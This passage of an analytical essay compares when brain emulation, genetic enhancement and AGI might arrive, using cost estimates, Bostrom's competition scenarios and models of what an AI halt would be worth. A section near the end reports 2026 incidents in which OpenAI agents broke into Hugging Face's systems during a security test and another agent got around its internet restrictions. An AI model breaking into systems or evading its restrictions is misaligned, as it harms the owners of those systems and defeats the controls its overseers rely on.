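Schons's dates for the first human emulation run from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, or roughly 20 to 70 years from now. At ten times the usual pace, that work would take 2 to 7 years. But Amodei thinks uploading will probably take longer than his 5-to-10-year window, although he considers it almost certainly possible in principle. He must either think uploading is further away than Schons does or expect something other than research to delay it. He mentions "technological and societal challenges" without describing them. One likely challenge is that scanning a living volunteer would destroy her brain, which most legal systems would treat as homicide even if an emulation woke up afterwards.

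Amodei may also overestimate what biologists would have achieved in a century without AI. He expects the human lifespan to double, partly because life expectancy has already risen so much. But it rose mostly because fewer people died young, and the longest human lives have hardly become longer.

Binder's and Amodei's estimates are compatible if Binder's is close to the minimum time the laboratory work would take and Amodei's includes delays from law and public opinion. An upload within a year of AGI looks unlikely on either estimate. If the cell experiments went well and some country allowed the scan, an upload within ten years would be plausible.

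### Why children would still take years to grow up

Faster research would help genetic enhancement much less. Suppose that laboratories would need another 15 years to learn how to make hundreds of safe edits in an embryo, and that the child starts work at 25. If AI made the research ten times as fast, the total wait would fall from

15 + 25 = 40 years

to

1.5 + 25 = 26.5 years

Making research ten times faster cuts the wait by only a third. Even if the research took no time, the wait would still be 25 years.

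Childhood is hard to shorten because a child's brain develops partly in response to experience, and because the child has to learn what an adult needs to know. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thinks that evolution could probably make pregnancy and the years before puberty somewhat shorter. Biologists might do it sooner, but they would have to experiment on children and wait years to see whether the children turned out well.

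Uploads could avoid this wait by copying adults, and Bostrom suggests that their population could double in a matter of days.

Advanced AI could change which of the other two technologies affects the world first. Without AGI, genetically edited children might well grow up before anyone emulated a human brain. If AGI arrived in 2030, an emulation might follow in the 2030s, while a child edited in 2032 would not turn 25 until 2057.

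### What it would cost to run an emulation

An emulation that arrived soon after AGI would still need a computer, and Binder thinks the computer would be enormous. The emulation would have to keep the current state of about 170 trillion synapses in fast memory. Even after discarding the weakest synapses, he estimates that this takes about 2 petabytes, and a leading AI chip of recent years, NVIDIA's H100, holds 80 gigabytes:

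2 petabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 25,000 chips

His central estimate is 20,000 chips, with a range from 10,000 to 40,000. At a rental price of $2 an hour each, the cost is

20,000 × $2 = $40,000 an hour

Binder thinks an emulation could run at up to about five times human speed, so one hour of computing would produce one to five hours of human work, at $8,000 to $40,000 per person-hour. He estimates that a senior professional costs about $200 an hour, which would make the emulation 40 to 200 times as expensive.

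The need to keep the chips synchronized limits the simulation's speed. The simulation moves forward a tenth of a millisecond at a time, and every chip must finish one step before any can begin the next. At five times human speed, the computer has 20 microseconds for each step. The calculations for the neurons alone take about 11, which leaves some time for the chips to exchange signals. At ten times human speed, it would have only 10 microseconds, too little even for the calculations.

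Very few emulations could run at once. According to the forecast Binder uses, the world will have AI chips equivalent to about 40 million H100s at the end of 2026. All of those chips together could run 2,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 20.

This makes one popular use of uploading much less attractive. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue, discusses a proposal to upload people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want. Its organiser describes the hope that "we 'simply' run them faster". At five times human speed, Salamon's team with a four-year lead would have 20 subjective years instead of 4,000. That might still be useful, but a hundred such researchers would need 2 million chips, and AI systems that could do similar research would probably have arrived first.

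### Whether emulations could become cheap enough

Hanson expects ems to be fast and cheap. The contract lawyer in his 1994 example could live on $20,000 a year. On Binder's numbers, each year of her life would cost $70 million even at the most economical speed:

$8,000 × 24 × 365 ≈ $70 million

That is about 3,500 times Hanson's figure. If the price of computing halved every two years, making up the difference would take 12 halvings, or about 24 years. Matching the senior professional's $200 an hour would take 11 to 15 years.

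Much of this disagreement is about which computers ems would run on. Hanson assumed molecular-scale machines in 1994, while Binder prices chips that companies can rent now. Ems in Hanson's economy would run 1,200 times faster than people, which would give the computer about 83 nanoseconds for each of Binder's steps. Light travels only 25 metres in that time, so a data centre full of separate chips could not keep up. A computer small enough to hold in one hand might keep up, but nobody has built one that powerful. AI might help people develop one, in which case Hanson's speeds could become possible some years after AGI.

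Faster or cheaper chips would not help emulations compete with AI, however, because AI systems would run on the same chips. Binder calculates that the 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, which needs 8 to 16 chips per copy. If future models needed a hundred chips each, the same hardware could still run 200 copies. To compete, an emulation would have to do as much useful work as all the AI copies that could run on its chips.

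AI could make emulations more expensive to run for a while. If firms would pay $200 for an hour of an AI's work, and the AI ran on 16 chips, each chip could earn its owner up to $12.50 an hour, so the owner would have little reason to rent it to an emulation for $2.

If AGI turned out to need far more computing than today's models, such as 20,000 chips, it would have no cost advantage over an emulation. But by the time emulations exist, AI developers will probably have had a year or more to make their systems cheaper. They can also change anything that wastes computing, while a faithful copy of a brain has to keep the brain's inefficiencies.

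Distillation might remove some of them. Engineers would train a smaller neural network to imitate the full emulation, much as AI companies train small models to imitate large ones. Binder cites an estimate that 10¹⁵ operations a second may be enough to do the brain's cognitive work. His own design needs about 6 × 10¹⁷, or 600 times as many. If the cost fell in proportion, an hour would cost

$40,000 ÷ 600 ≈ $67

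which is less than the professional charges. Binder does not claim that distillation would achieve this, and he couldn't work out how far it would go.

Keeping the copy faithful would be difficult. Engineers could probably train a small network to reproduce what the emulation does in the next few seconds, because a short run supplies plenty of examples. To reproduce how someone changes her mind over a year, they might have to run the full emulation for a subjective year, which would cost about $70 million and put a possibly conscious person through that year just to collect training data. A network trained only on her short-term behaviour might answer emails convincingly, but it would be a simulation of her, not an emulation. That would be good enough for most employers, though an AI that didn't imitate anyone would probably be cheaper still.

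### Why people might upload anyway

Binder's argument about cost applies to work that any capable mind could do. A woman with a terminal illness may want to upload because she hopes to survive, and running a cheaper AI instead would not achieve that. Her choice depends on whether she thinks the upload would be conscious and would be her.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues that an upload would probably be conscious. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with computer circuits that behave in exactly the same way. If the result were not conscious, her experience must have either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded gradually. Both would be strange, the second because she would go on saying and apparently believing that nothing had changed while most of her experience was gone. Chalmers concludes that consciousness would probably remain throughout, and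 adds that people who saw friends behaving normally after a partial replacement would find it hard to think otherwise.

Chalmers is much less sure that the upload would be the same person. Suppose a machine scans Dave without harming him and starts a digital copy. Most people would say that the man who walks out of the laboratory is Dave and the copy is somebody else. If so, it is hard to see why destroying Dave's brain during the scan would make the copy Dave. One reply is that a person survives as whatever continues him most closely, so the copy is Dave only if the original is gone. Chalmers leans towards the optimistic view that a person survives uploading, but says he would hesitate before undergoing the destructive kind.

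Demand would therefore probably come first from people who expected to die soon anyway. Few of them could pay tens of millions of dollars a year, but some might ask a clinic to preserve their brains until computing became cheaper. Uploading might therefore not become common until long after the first success.

Chalmers also gives a reason for healthy people to upload. He thinks humans will probably have to "dispense with our biological core entirely" to match the speed and capacity of machines. They could replace the brain gradually, or scan it and then enhance the copy. In 2010 he described four possible futures for people in a world with much more intelligent machines: they could die out, live apart from the machines, live alongside them as inferiors, or, as he preferred, become superintelligent themselves.

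Uploading alone would not let people keep up with advanced AI. A faithful copy of a person running at five times human speed would soon fall behind AI systems that were more intelligent as well as faster, so the uploaded person would have to keep altering their own mind. Binder points out that small chemical changes already affect personality, and that making someone much more intelligent is a far larger change. Someone who kept pace might end up with almost nothing in common with the person who uploaded. Chalmers is probably right that people can't keep up without leaving biology behind, but his argument doesn't show that they would still be recognisable if they did.

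### What demand would remain for genetic change

Even if genetic engineering becomes a niche activity in Tyler's and Moravec's sense, with little influence on the long-run future, a great many people might still use it.

Health gives parents the clearest reason to keep editing or selecting embryos after advanced AI. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* notes that Amodei expects AI to help prevent and treat nearly all inherited diseases. Prevention could involve embryo methods, but good treatments would make them less necessary. Parents would have much less reason to edit an embryo to prevent sickle-cell disease if doctors could cure a child with one injection. Embryo methods would still be useful for conditions that do their damage before birth, and some families would rather remove a harmful variant once than treat it in every generation.

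Some parents would also care about height, looks or temperament. Machines can't substitute for this, because these parents want a particular kind of child. Others may want a child who shares a trait they consider part of their identity, and some deaf couples have already tried to have deaf children. Amodei predicts more "biological freedom and self-expression", which could make people much more varied without making any of them more powerful.

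Space settlement could also create demand for genetic enhancement. Astronauts in weightlessness lose bone quickly, and radiation outside the Earth's magnetic field damages DNA. Settlers might want stronger bones or better DNA repair, and those who planned for their families to live on Mars for generations might want their children to inherit both. Machines don't need air or food, so they would probably do most of the early work of settlement, and edited humans would go because they wanted to live there.

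New treatments for adults could make some of these changes to embryos unnecessary. In an online argument about embryo selection for intelligence, one participant thought molecular nanotechnology would probably arrive before the first selected children grew up. Medical devices could then make the same improvements in any adult, with no need to wait a generation.

His opponent replied that selecting embryos requires much less knowledge than reproducing the same effects in adults. A laboratory can select an embryo using only a statistical score, without knowing what any of the variants does or even what a neuron is. To reproduce the effects in an adult, biologists would have to work out what perhaps 10,000 variants do and when in life they do it. The opponent added that some changes come too late for adults. For example, giving an adult iodine does not reverse the severe intellectual disability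 that iodine deficiency early in life can cause.

Advanced AI would weaken the point about knowledge, since it could speed up research into what 10,000 variants do. The iodine example is harder to answer, because by adulthood the brain has already grown without the iodine it needed, and even a complete understanding of the cause would not rebuild it. But an adult treatment might not have to reproduce the effects of the genes. Doctors could perhaps grow new connections, or use a drug that improved memory in some other way. Amodei expects AI-assisted neuroscience to expand people's cognitive abilities greatly within 5 to 10 years.

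If he is right, a child edited as an embryo in the year powerful AI arrived would be at most ten when adults could buy similar improvements. Many parents might then prefer to leave the embryo unedited and let their child decide later, when the methods would be better and she could consent. Editing embryos for intelligence would remain worthwhile mainly for changes that must happen while the brain is growing.

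This supports the niche claim as it applies to intelligence. People might edit embryos for many other reasons, perhaps in very large numbers, but few of those edits would give them much more influence over machines or governments.

### What competition could remove

Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* is about what happens to any kind of mind that is less efficient than its rivals. He warns against assuming that evolution will keep producing things we value, and presents two scenarios as possibilities, not forecasts.

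In "Mindless Outsourcers", people upload and then begin renting mental skills instead of keeping their own. An upload who needs to do her accounts rents an arithmetic module. Later she rents modules for language and finally for decisions about her own life. Uploads who prefer to do everything themselves are less efficient, and over time they lose out to the rest. Eventually the economy may consist of extremely capable systems, none of which is conscious. Bostrom compares this to an uninhabited society, with great wealth and nobody to enjoy it.

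In the "All-Work-And-No-Fun" scenario, minds remain conscious, but competition eliminates friendship, games, music and everything else that does not increase output. The survivors spend all their time on dull, repetitive work.

People today rarely try to have as many descendants as possible. Hardly any men, for example, donate to every sperm bank they can find. Bostrom explains that our preferences evolved in very different conditions and that human generations are too long for evolution to have caught up. Uploads and AI systems, however, can copy themselves at once, so if even a few tried to multiply as fast as possible, their copies could soon outnumber everyone else's.

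Art and humour might survive if they had a practical use. Some biologists think people developed them partly to show off their intelligence or health, as a peacock does with its tail. Bostrom doubts that this would protect them. Minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and they could prove their abilities with less effort by letting an auditor inspect them.

Bostrom's argument about modules is less certain. An upload's skill with language may depend so heavily on the rest of her mind that she can't replace it with a standard part, and Bostrom acknowledges that human-sized minds might be the most efficient kind. If AI arrives first, however, this uncertainty hardly matters, because Binder's cost figures suggest that whole uploads would already be less efficient than AI before anyone began to sell parts of minds.

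Being less efficient does not have to mean dying out. Bostrom distinguishes minds that lose their resources from minds that keep what they have but own a shrinking share of the total. Suppose that humans and uploads begin with half the world's wealth, and that theirs grows by 2% a year while the rest grows by 10%. After fifty years their wealth has multiplied by 2.7 and the rest by 117, so their share is

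2.7 ÷ (2.7 + 117) ≈ 2%

They would be nearly three times as rich as before but have very little influence. This is a niche much like Tyler's and Moravec's. Bostrom would still call it a disaster, because most of the universe's resources would go to minds that might not enjoy anything.

### How less efficient minds could keep their influence

Bostrom thinks people could change the outcome by changing the economic incentives. A government could tax the use of mindless modules and use the money to subsidise minds that have experiences and interests of their own. The modules would still do the jobs where they were most useful, but they would no longer displace everyone else.

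He thinks a single country could not keep this up for long, because rivals that did not tax efficiency would grow faster and eventually overtake it. He therefore argues that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with one independent decision-making power at the highest level, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) says that singletons could be good, bad or neutral. The risk of a bad one is a serious drawback, because a singleton has no outside rivals that could correct a terrible choice.

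People might not need a world authority if competition were slow or existing law were strong enough. Retired people, for example, produce little for sale, but they own a great deal and vote in large numbers, and the law still protects their savings and votes. It could protect humans among machines in the same way, by allowing only humans to vote and ensuring that they own the companies that run the AI.

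Property and voting rights depend on someone enforcing them. Today's police, judges and soldiers have a reason to protect the rights of old people, because they expect to be old one day. If AI systems did those jobs, owners would be relying on machines to protect rights that didn't benefit the machines. Bostrom warns that powerful minds without human interests might take what they wanted, or gradually persuade governments to change the law in their favour. Legal protection would therefore work only if the machines reliably obeyed the law.

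Whoever writes the rules early may keep an advantage for a very long time. Wyoming has as many US senators as California, which has more than sixty times as many people, because of a bargain the founders made in 1787. Bostrom describes a stronger version, in which advanced minds can permanently bind themselves to an alliance and prove that they have. Less efficient minds that joined the winning side before the struggle ended could then be safe forever, even though they would have lost any later contest.

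This would help the humans alive when AGI arrived, because they would already have property, votes and governments. It would help uploads much less. Courts would have to decide whether an upload was legally the same person as the original, and Chalmers notes that if the original were still alive, it would be natural to deny the copy his possessions. Lawmakers would also have a good reason not to give uploads the vote, since one upload could make a million copies of herself the day before an election.

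Edited children would not have this problem, because they would be citizens from birth, inherit their parents' property and vote at 18. If the law kept humans in charge of AI for several generations, most voters might eventually be people whose parents had chosen some of their genes. Greater intelligence might make little difference by then, because machines would do most of the difficult thinking. But if many parents had chosen calmer or more obedient children, those children might want different things from their governments, and so from the machines. Bostrom similarly warns that the values of the people who set up the rules may not last. Genetic engineering could thus influence the long-run future by changing what voters want, even if it made no one more capable than a machine.

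## Whether a halt on AI could change the order

The odds given so far for AI coming first apply only if nobody deliberately delays it. Some people think the order of arrival is partly a choice. They want governments to halt the development of advanced AI for long enough to produce smarter people, through genetic enhancement or uploading, and let those people decide what to do about AI.

### Choosing which technology to speed up

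The general idea comes from Bostrom, who in 2002 called it differential technological development. If people will eventually invent everything they can, trying to prevent a dangerous technology forever may be hopeless, but they can still slow down technologies that make a catastrophe more likely and speed up those that protect against one. For example, a vaccine saves far more lives if it is ready a year before an epidemic than if it arrives a year after.

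*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this idea to superintelligence. Delay tends to reduce the total risk of a permanent catastrophe if AI accounts for much of it. If AI accounts for little, delay tends to increase the total, presumably because humanity spends longer exposed to dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence could have removed. According to the paper, cognitive enhancement could lower the risk from AI, while war or a hardware overhang could raise it. A hardware overhang builds up when chips keep improving but developers can't use them for AI, so AI may advance very suddenly once they can.

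### What MIRI wants a halt for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the best-known supporter of a long halt. Yudkowsky co-founded it as the Singularity Institute, which held the 2011 emulation workshop. Nate Soares is now MIRI's president. MIRI (2026) considers catastrophe the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods. It also published an article in The Hill urging the American government to lead a global halt (*Announcing*, 2026).

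In 2024, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky think humanity should not try to solve alignment "at its current level of cognitive ability". They would rather use a halt on AI to enhance people first, for example by uploading them, and leave alignment to the smarter people who result.

They don't expect those people to compete with AI. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls any attempt to keep up with AI "doomed" but still recommends enhancing people. Another part, *Why would making humans smarter help?*, suggests that people a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to notice when they are fooling themselves. This matters because someone who wrongly believes a superintelligence is safe may not get a second chance, unlike an engineer whose bridge collapses.

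The plan depends almost entirely on the halt. A child takes about two decades to grow up, and MIRI's *The Problem* says the institute's researchers would be "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still that far away.

A strict halt would probably help genetic enhancement more than uploading. Bostrom writes that Yudkowsky and Soares want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it, and research into better AI algorithms. Genetics laboratories could mostly carry on under such a ban. But a single emulation might need 20,000 advanced chips, and inspectors would be looking for data centres of that size. Governments could exempt emulation, but they would then have to stop anyone from using the same chips to train an AI.

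### What a ten-year head start is worth

*FAQ* estimates the value of speeding up genetic enhancement. It again gives AGI a 5% yearly chance of arriving, and assumes that AGI will destroy humanity unless people have found a remedy. The remedy might be a safe way to build AGI or a ban that lasts. If enhanced people find it in 40 years instead of 50, the chance of catastrophe falls by

0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 5 percentage points

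This is the chance that AGI arrives between year 40 and year 50. If the yearly chance is 10%, the same head start adds only about 1 percentage point.

Five points matter a great deal when the alternative is extinction. But even when enhancement gets the head start, AGI arrives before the remedy 87% of the time, so speeding up enhancement alone would seldom change the order.

The result depends heavily on when AGI is likely to arrive. With a constant yearly chance, the median waits used earlier to compare AI with emulation give these values:

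| Median wait for AGI | Chance of no AGI after 40 years | Value of a ten-year head start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 0.1% | 0.1 points |
| 10 years | 6% | 3.1 points |
| 13.5 years (5% a year) | 13% | 5.2 points |
| 24 years | 31% | 7.9 points |
| 31 years | 41% | 8.2 points |

Someone who expects AGI around 2030 should therefore think the head start is worth almost nothing. The yearly chance of AGI arriving may not be constant either. If AGI has not arrived by 2045 because current methods have failed, it may also be unlikely to arrive in the 2060s or 2070s, which would reduce the value of the head start.

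A ten-year gain is also optimistic, and the essay doesn't say what it would cost. Bringing the remedy forward one year, from year 50 to year 49, raises the chance that it arrives in time by about 0.4 percentage points. In *The benefit of intervening sooner*, the blogger tsvibt (2022) concedes that even five years may be too much to hope for. The post uses a more detailed model, in which enhanced people have no chance of solving alignment for the first 20 years after the method is invented. They then have to complete ten stages of research, averaging two years each. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI, having the method in 5 years instead of 10 raises the plan's chance of succeeding in time by 2.3 percentage points, to only about 10%.

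Both calculations also assume that AGI would certainly be disastrous without the remedy and that the remedy would work. If each assumption independently had a 50% chance of being true, the 5.2 points would shrink to 1.3.

A halt would make the head start much more valuable. Suppose that governments stop AI for 30 years, and that the yearly chance of AGI then returns to 5%. A remedy in year 40 now has to beat only ten years of risk, and one in year 50 has to beat twenty:

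0.95¹⁰ − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.599 − 0.358 ≈ 24 percentage points

The remedy would also come first 60% of the time instead of 13%. *FAQ* points out that, in this model, extending the halt by a year helps as much as finding the remedy a year sooner. But a halt that ended without a remedy would only postpone AGI. If the halt lasted more than 50 years, the remedy would arrive in time anyway, so the head start would make no difference.

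### Why the estimate for emulation is so much lower

Binder makes a similar calculation for emulation and gets a far smaller result. He imagines a halt on AI that begins after AGI has arrived, with emulation researchers using AI to finish their work in about 12 months. In this scenario, $100 million spent on emulation research before AGI would bring the first emulation forward by only about 0.3 months, because AI could quickly redo most of the earlier research.

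That gain matters only if the halt would have collapsed during those 0.3 months. If the risk of collapse is the same every month, the chance of this is at most

0.3 ÷ (2.718 × 12) ≈ 0.9%

Binder uses 0.3% because the risk of collapse is unlikely to have exactly the value that gives this maximum. He then guesses that there is a 10% chance that emulations would be useful for safety and a 10% chance that politics would permit a halt if they were, which makes 1% for both. If emulations did arrive in time, he supposes that they would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. The benefit of the $100 million is therefore

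0.3% × 1% × 10% = 0.0003%

or 3 chances in a million. The 5.2 points for genetic enhancement are about 17,000 times as much, and three inputs account for the difference:

| Input | Genetic enhancement (*FAQ*) | Emulation (Binder) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the time saved makes the difference | 5.2% | 0.3% | 17 |
| Chance that the plan is useful and politically possible | 100% (assumed) | 1% | 100 |
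| Reduction in risk if it succeeds | 100 points (assumed) | 10 points | 10 |

The enhancement calculation assumes two things that Binder tries to estimate, and this accounts for a factor of 1,000. With his numbers for them, its result would fall from 5.2 points to about 0.005. That reduction would be too large, because enhanced people could arrive in time without a halt if AGI took a long time, whereas Binder thinks emulations could matter only during a halt. His two 10% figures are also guesses. If they were 50% and 30%, the benefit of funding emulation would be 15 times as large, though still very small.

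The two calculations also measure different things. Binder estimates what $100 million would buy, while the ten-year head start comes with no cost estimate. It might cost far more than $100 million, or it might be impossible to buy at any price.

MIRI wants the halt to begin before AGI, so human researchers would have to finish emulation with much less help. Early funding would then save more time, but the whole project would also take much longer. If $100 million saved one year out of forty, the chance of its making the difference would be at most

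1 ÷ (2.718 × 40) ≈ 0.9%

The maximum is the same as before, because it depends only on the fraction of the total time saved. Starting the halt earlier therefore doesn't make funding emulation much more worthwhile, unless it also makes emulations more likely to be useful.

### Whether emulations would be safer than AI

An accurate emulation would have a person's motives, including compassion, without anyone having to work out how to program them. Some supporters accept that emulated people would eventually build a more powerful AI but, like Salamon, hope that emulations' extra speed would help them build it safely. But humanity would then go through two dangerous transitions instead of one, so emulation would be worthwhile only if it made the second considerably safer.

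Binder doubts that early emulations would be trustworthy, because small chemical errors might leave them effectively drunk or insane. Even a perfect copy of a kind and sensible woman would be in a situation nobody has experienced. She could duplicate herself and edit her own mind, and she might gain enormous power. Whoever controlled the computer could also abuse her, for instance by making thousands of copies and deleting the ones that refused to obey.

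Binder also argues that developers will have studied and tested their AI systems far more thoroughly than anyone could test an emulation. If ordinary training and testing can make AI reliably obedient, an expensive emulation adds little safety. But if alignment is as hard as MIRI believes, an emulation of a decent person might be the better choice despite the risks.

### Whether emulation research would help to build dangerous AI

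The main argument against emulation research is a stronger version of Bostrom's point that it could produce brain-inspired AI before it produces an emulation. People who make this argument accept that a complete human emulation might save humanity, but they think a project is far more likely to succeed only partly and give AI companies some of the brain's power without human values. The company Flourish has reportedly raised $500 million, and one of its neuroscientists says it wants to discover the brain's "core algorithm".

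Emulation researchers could try to keep their partial results secret, but the project would need many specialists for many years, and some of them would probably talk or change jobs. Copying the brain without understanding it, as Hanson proposed, would not solve the problem either, because AI companies could use the same tools to copy parts of the brain. Researchers would also be tempted to fill gaps in their knowledge with machine learning. The resulting emulation might seem human for 30 seconds and then slowly diverge, because it would not learn as a human does.

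Binder thinks the danger from extra funding is tiny. He guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million is about 7% of what the world spends in a year on the relevant neuroscience. For each year before AGI, this would speed up AI by

0.03 × 0.07 × 365 ≈ 0.8 days

He then treats the total effect as roughly a day. Opponents of emulation research reply that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far because nobody has yet copied anything powerful from a brain. Both sides could be right if the first $100 million spent does almost no harm and the last $100 million does a great deal.

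Mapping the brain's wiring is probably safer than studying how neurons learn, because the maps would be less useful to AI developers. A cautious funder might therefore pay only for maps. But an emulation that can't learn would be of little use, so researchers would eventually need the learning rules too. Those rules would be especially dangerous during a halt, because the brain runs on about 20 watts, and an AI that used its methods might need so little computing power that inspectors would never find it.

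### Whether smarter people would reduce the danger

tsvibt (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, gives several reasons to think that they would. (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification.) Doing good usually takes more understanding than doing harm, just as a surgeon has to know much more than someone who merely has a knife. Extra intelligence should therefore help people who want safe AI more than people who would build it carelessly. If enhanced scientists were already curing diseases, there would also be less reason to gamble on AGI. And cleverer AI researchers might see the danger themselves and stop.

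The post also argues that more intelligence would probably help, because making everyone less intelligent wouldn't reduce the danger and today's level is unlikely to be exactly the best one. The first premise is doubtful, because a species too unintelligent to design a computer chip would never be killed by its own AI, although it would be helpless against many other dangers.

The sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, makes the opposing case. It contrasts large training runs, which need expensive data centres, with theoretical research, which needs only an ordinary computer and is the hardest kind to regulate. Theoretical research also depends most on difficult new ideas, so intelligent people would speed it up the most. Lawmaking depends more on patient explanation and negotiation, mostly by adults who are already alive and would not be enhanced. Smarter people could therefore speed up AI research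 more than they helped efforts to restrain it. Many very intelligent people already choose to work on AI despite the warnings, partly for the money.

A halt would remove some of that temptation by closing the big AI projects, but it could not easily stop theoretical research. If enhanced people raised the yearly chance of AGI from 5% to 8% for the 15 years before they found a remedy, the ten-year head start would be worth about 3 percentage points instead of 5. If they never found a remedy, they would only have brought the catastrophe closer.

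Enhancement could also divide countries that need to cooperate. A commenter on *New cause area* imagines Bulgarians enhancing their children while Romanians ban the practice, and expects the Bulgarians to start treating Romanians as inferior. The two countries would then find it harder to enforce a global halt together.

Still, enhanced humans look like a safer alternative to AI than emulations. They would grow up in ordinary families and, unlike emulations, could not quickly make many copies of themselves. *FAQ* predicts that emulation will eventually work but describes it as "very dangerous".

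### How the 2026 pauses compare with a halt of decades

AI companies paused some of their work in 2026. In July, during a security test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its latest models, and a longer delay to its largest planned training run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, another OpenAI agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

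Each company was trying to fix its own security problems before continuing, and none of these pauses applied to its competitors. Even if every developer in the world had stopped for two weeks, the effect on the earlier calculation would have been tiny. With a 5% yearly chance of AGI and a remedy 50 years away, a one-year halt is worth 0.4 points, so a two-week halt is worth about

0.4 ÷ 26 ≈ 0.015 points

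In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, having the industry coordinate its pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Evaluators might catch dangerous behaviour early, but they wouldn't bring about a decades-long halt in AI development, and Amodei was asking only for a slower pace.

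Even some much more ambitious proposals would not delay AI for long enough. Rodriguez and Cox describe *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in which the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and verify that both sides comply. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, after a decade of cautious work on alignment. A child selected as an embryo today would be about 13 by then, and even an optimist like Schons doesn't expect the first human emulation until the late 2040s. AI would therefore still come first, though the plan might make it much safer.

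Changing the order would take something closer to the "Halt" in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a global moratorium that would begin once the world could monitor and restrict dangerous AI work. If the first heavily edited children turned 25 in 2065, the moratorium would have to last about 39 years to reach that date, compared with two weeks for OpenAI's pause. If it had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting that long would be 14%. If the yearly chance of collapse were 2%, it would be 45%. The moratorium would then have to continue while the enhanced adults looked for a remedy.

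Bostrom warns that poorly implemented pauses "could do more harm than good". If only the most careful countries stopped, less careful ones could take the lead. If every country stopped but the agreement collapsed in 2050, developers could resume with chips that had improved for 24 years, while the children born in 2040 would be ten years old.
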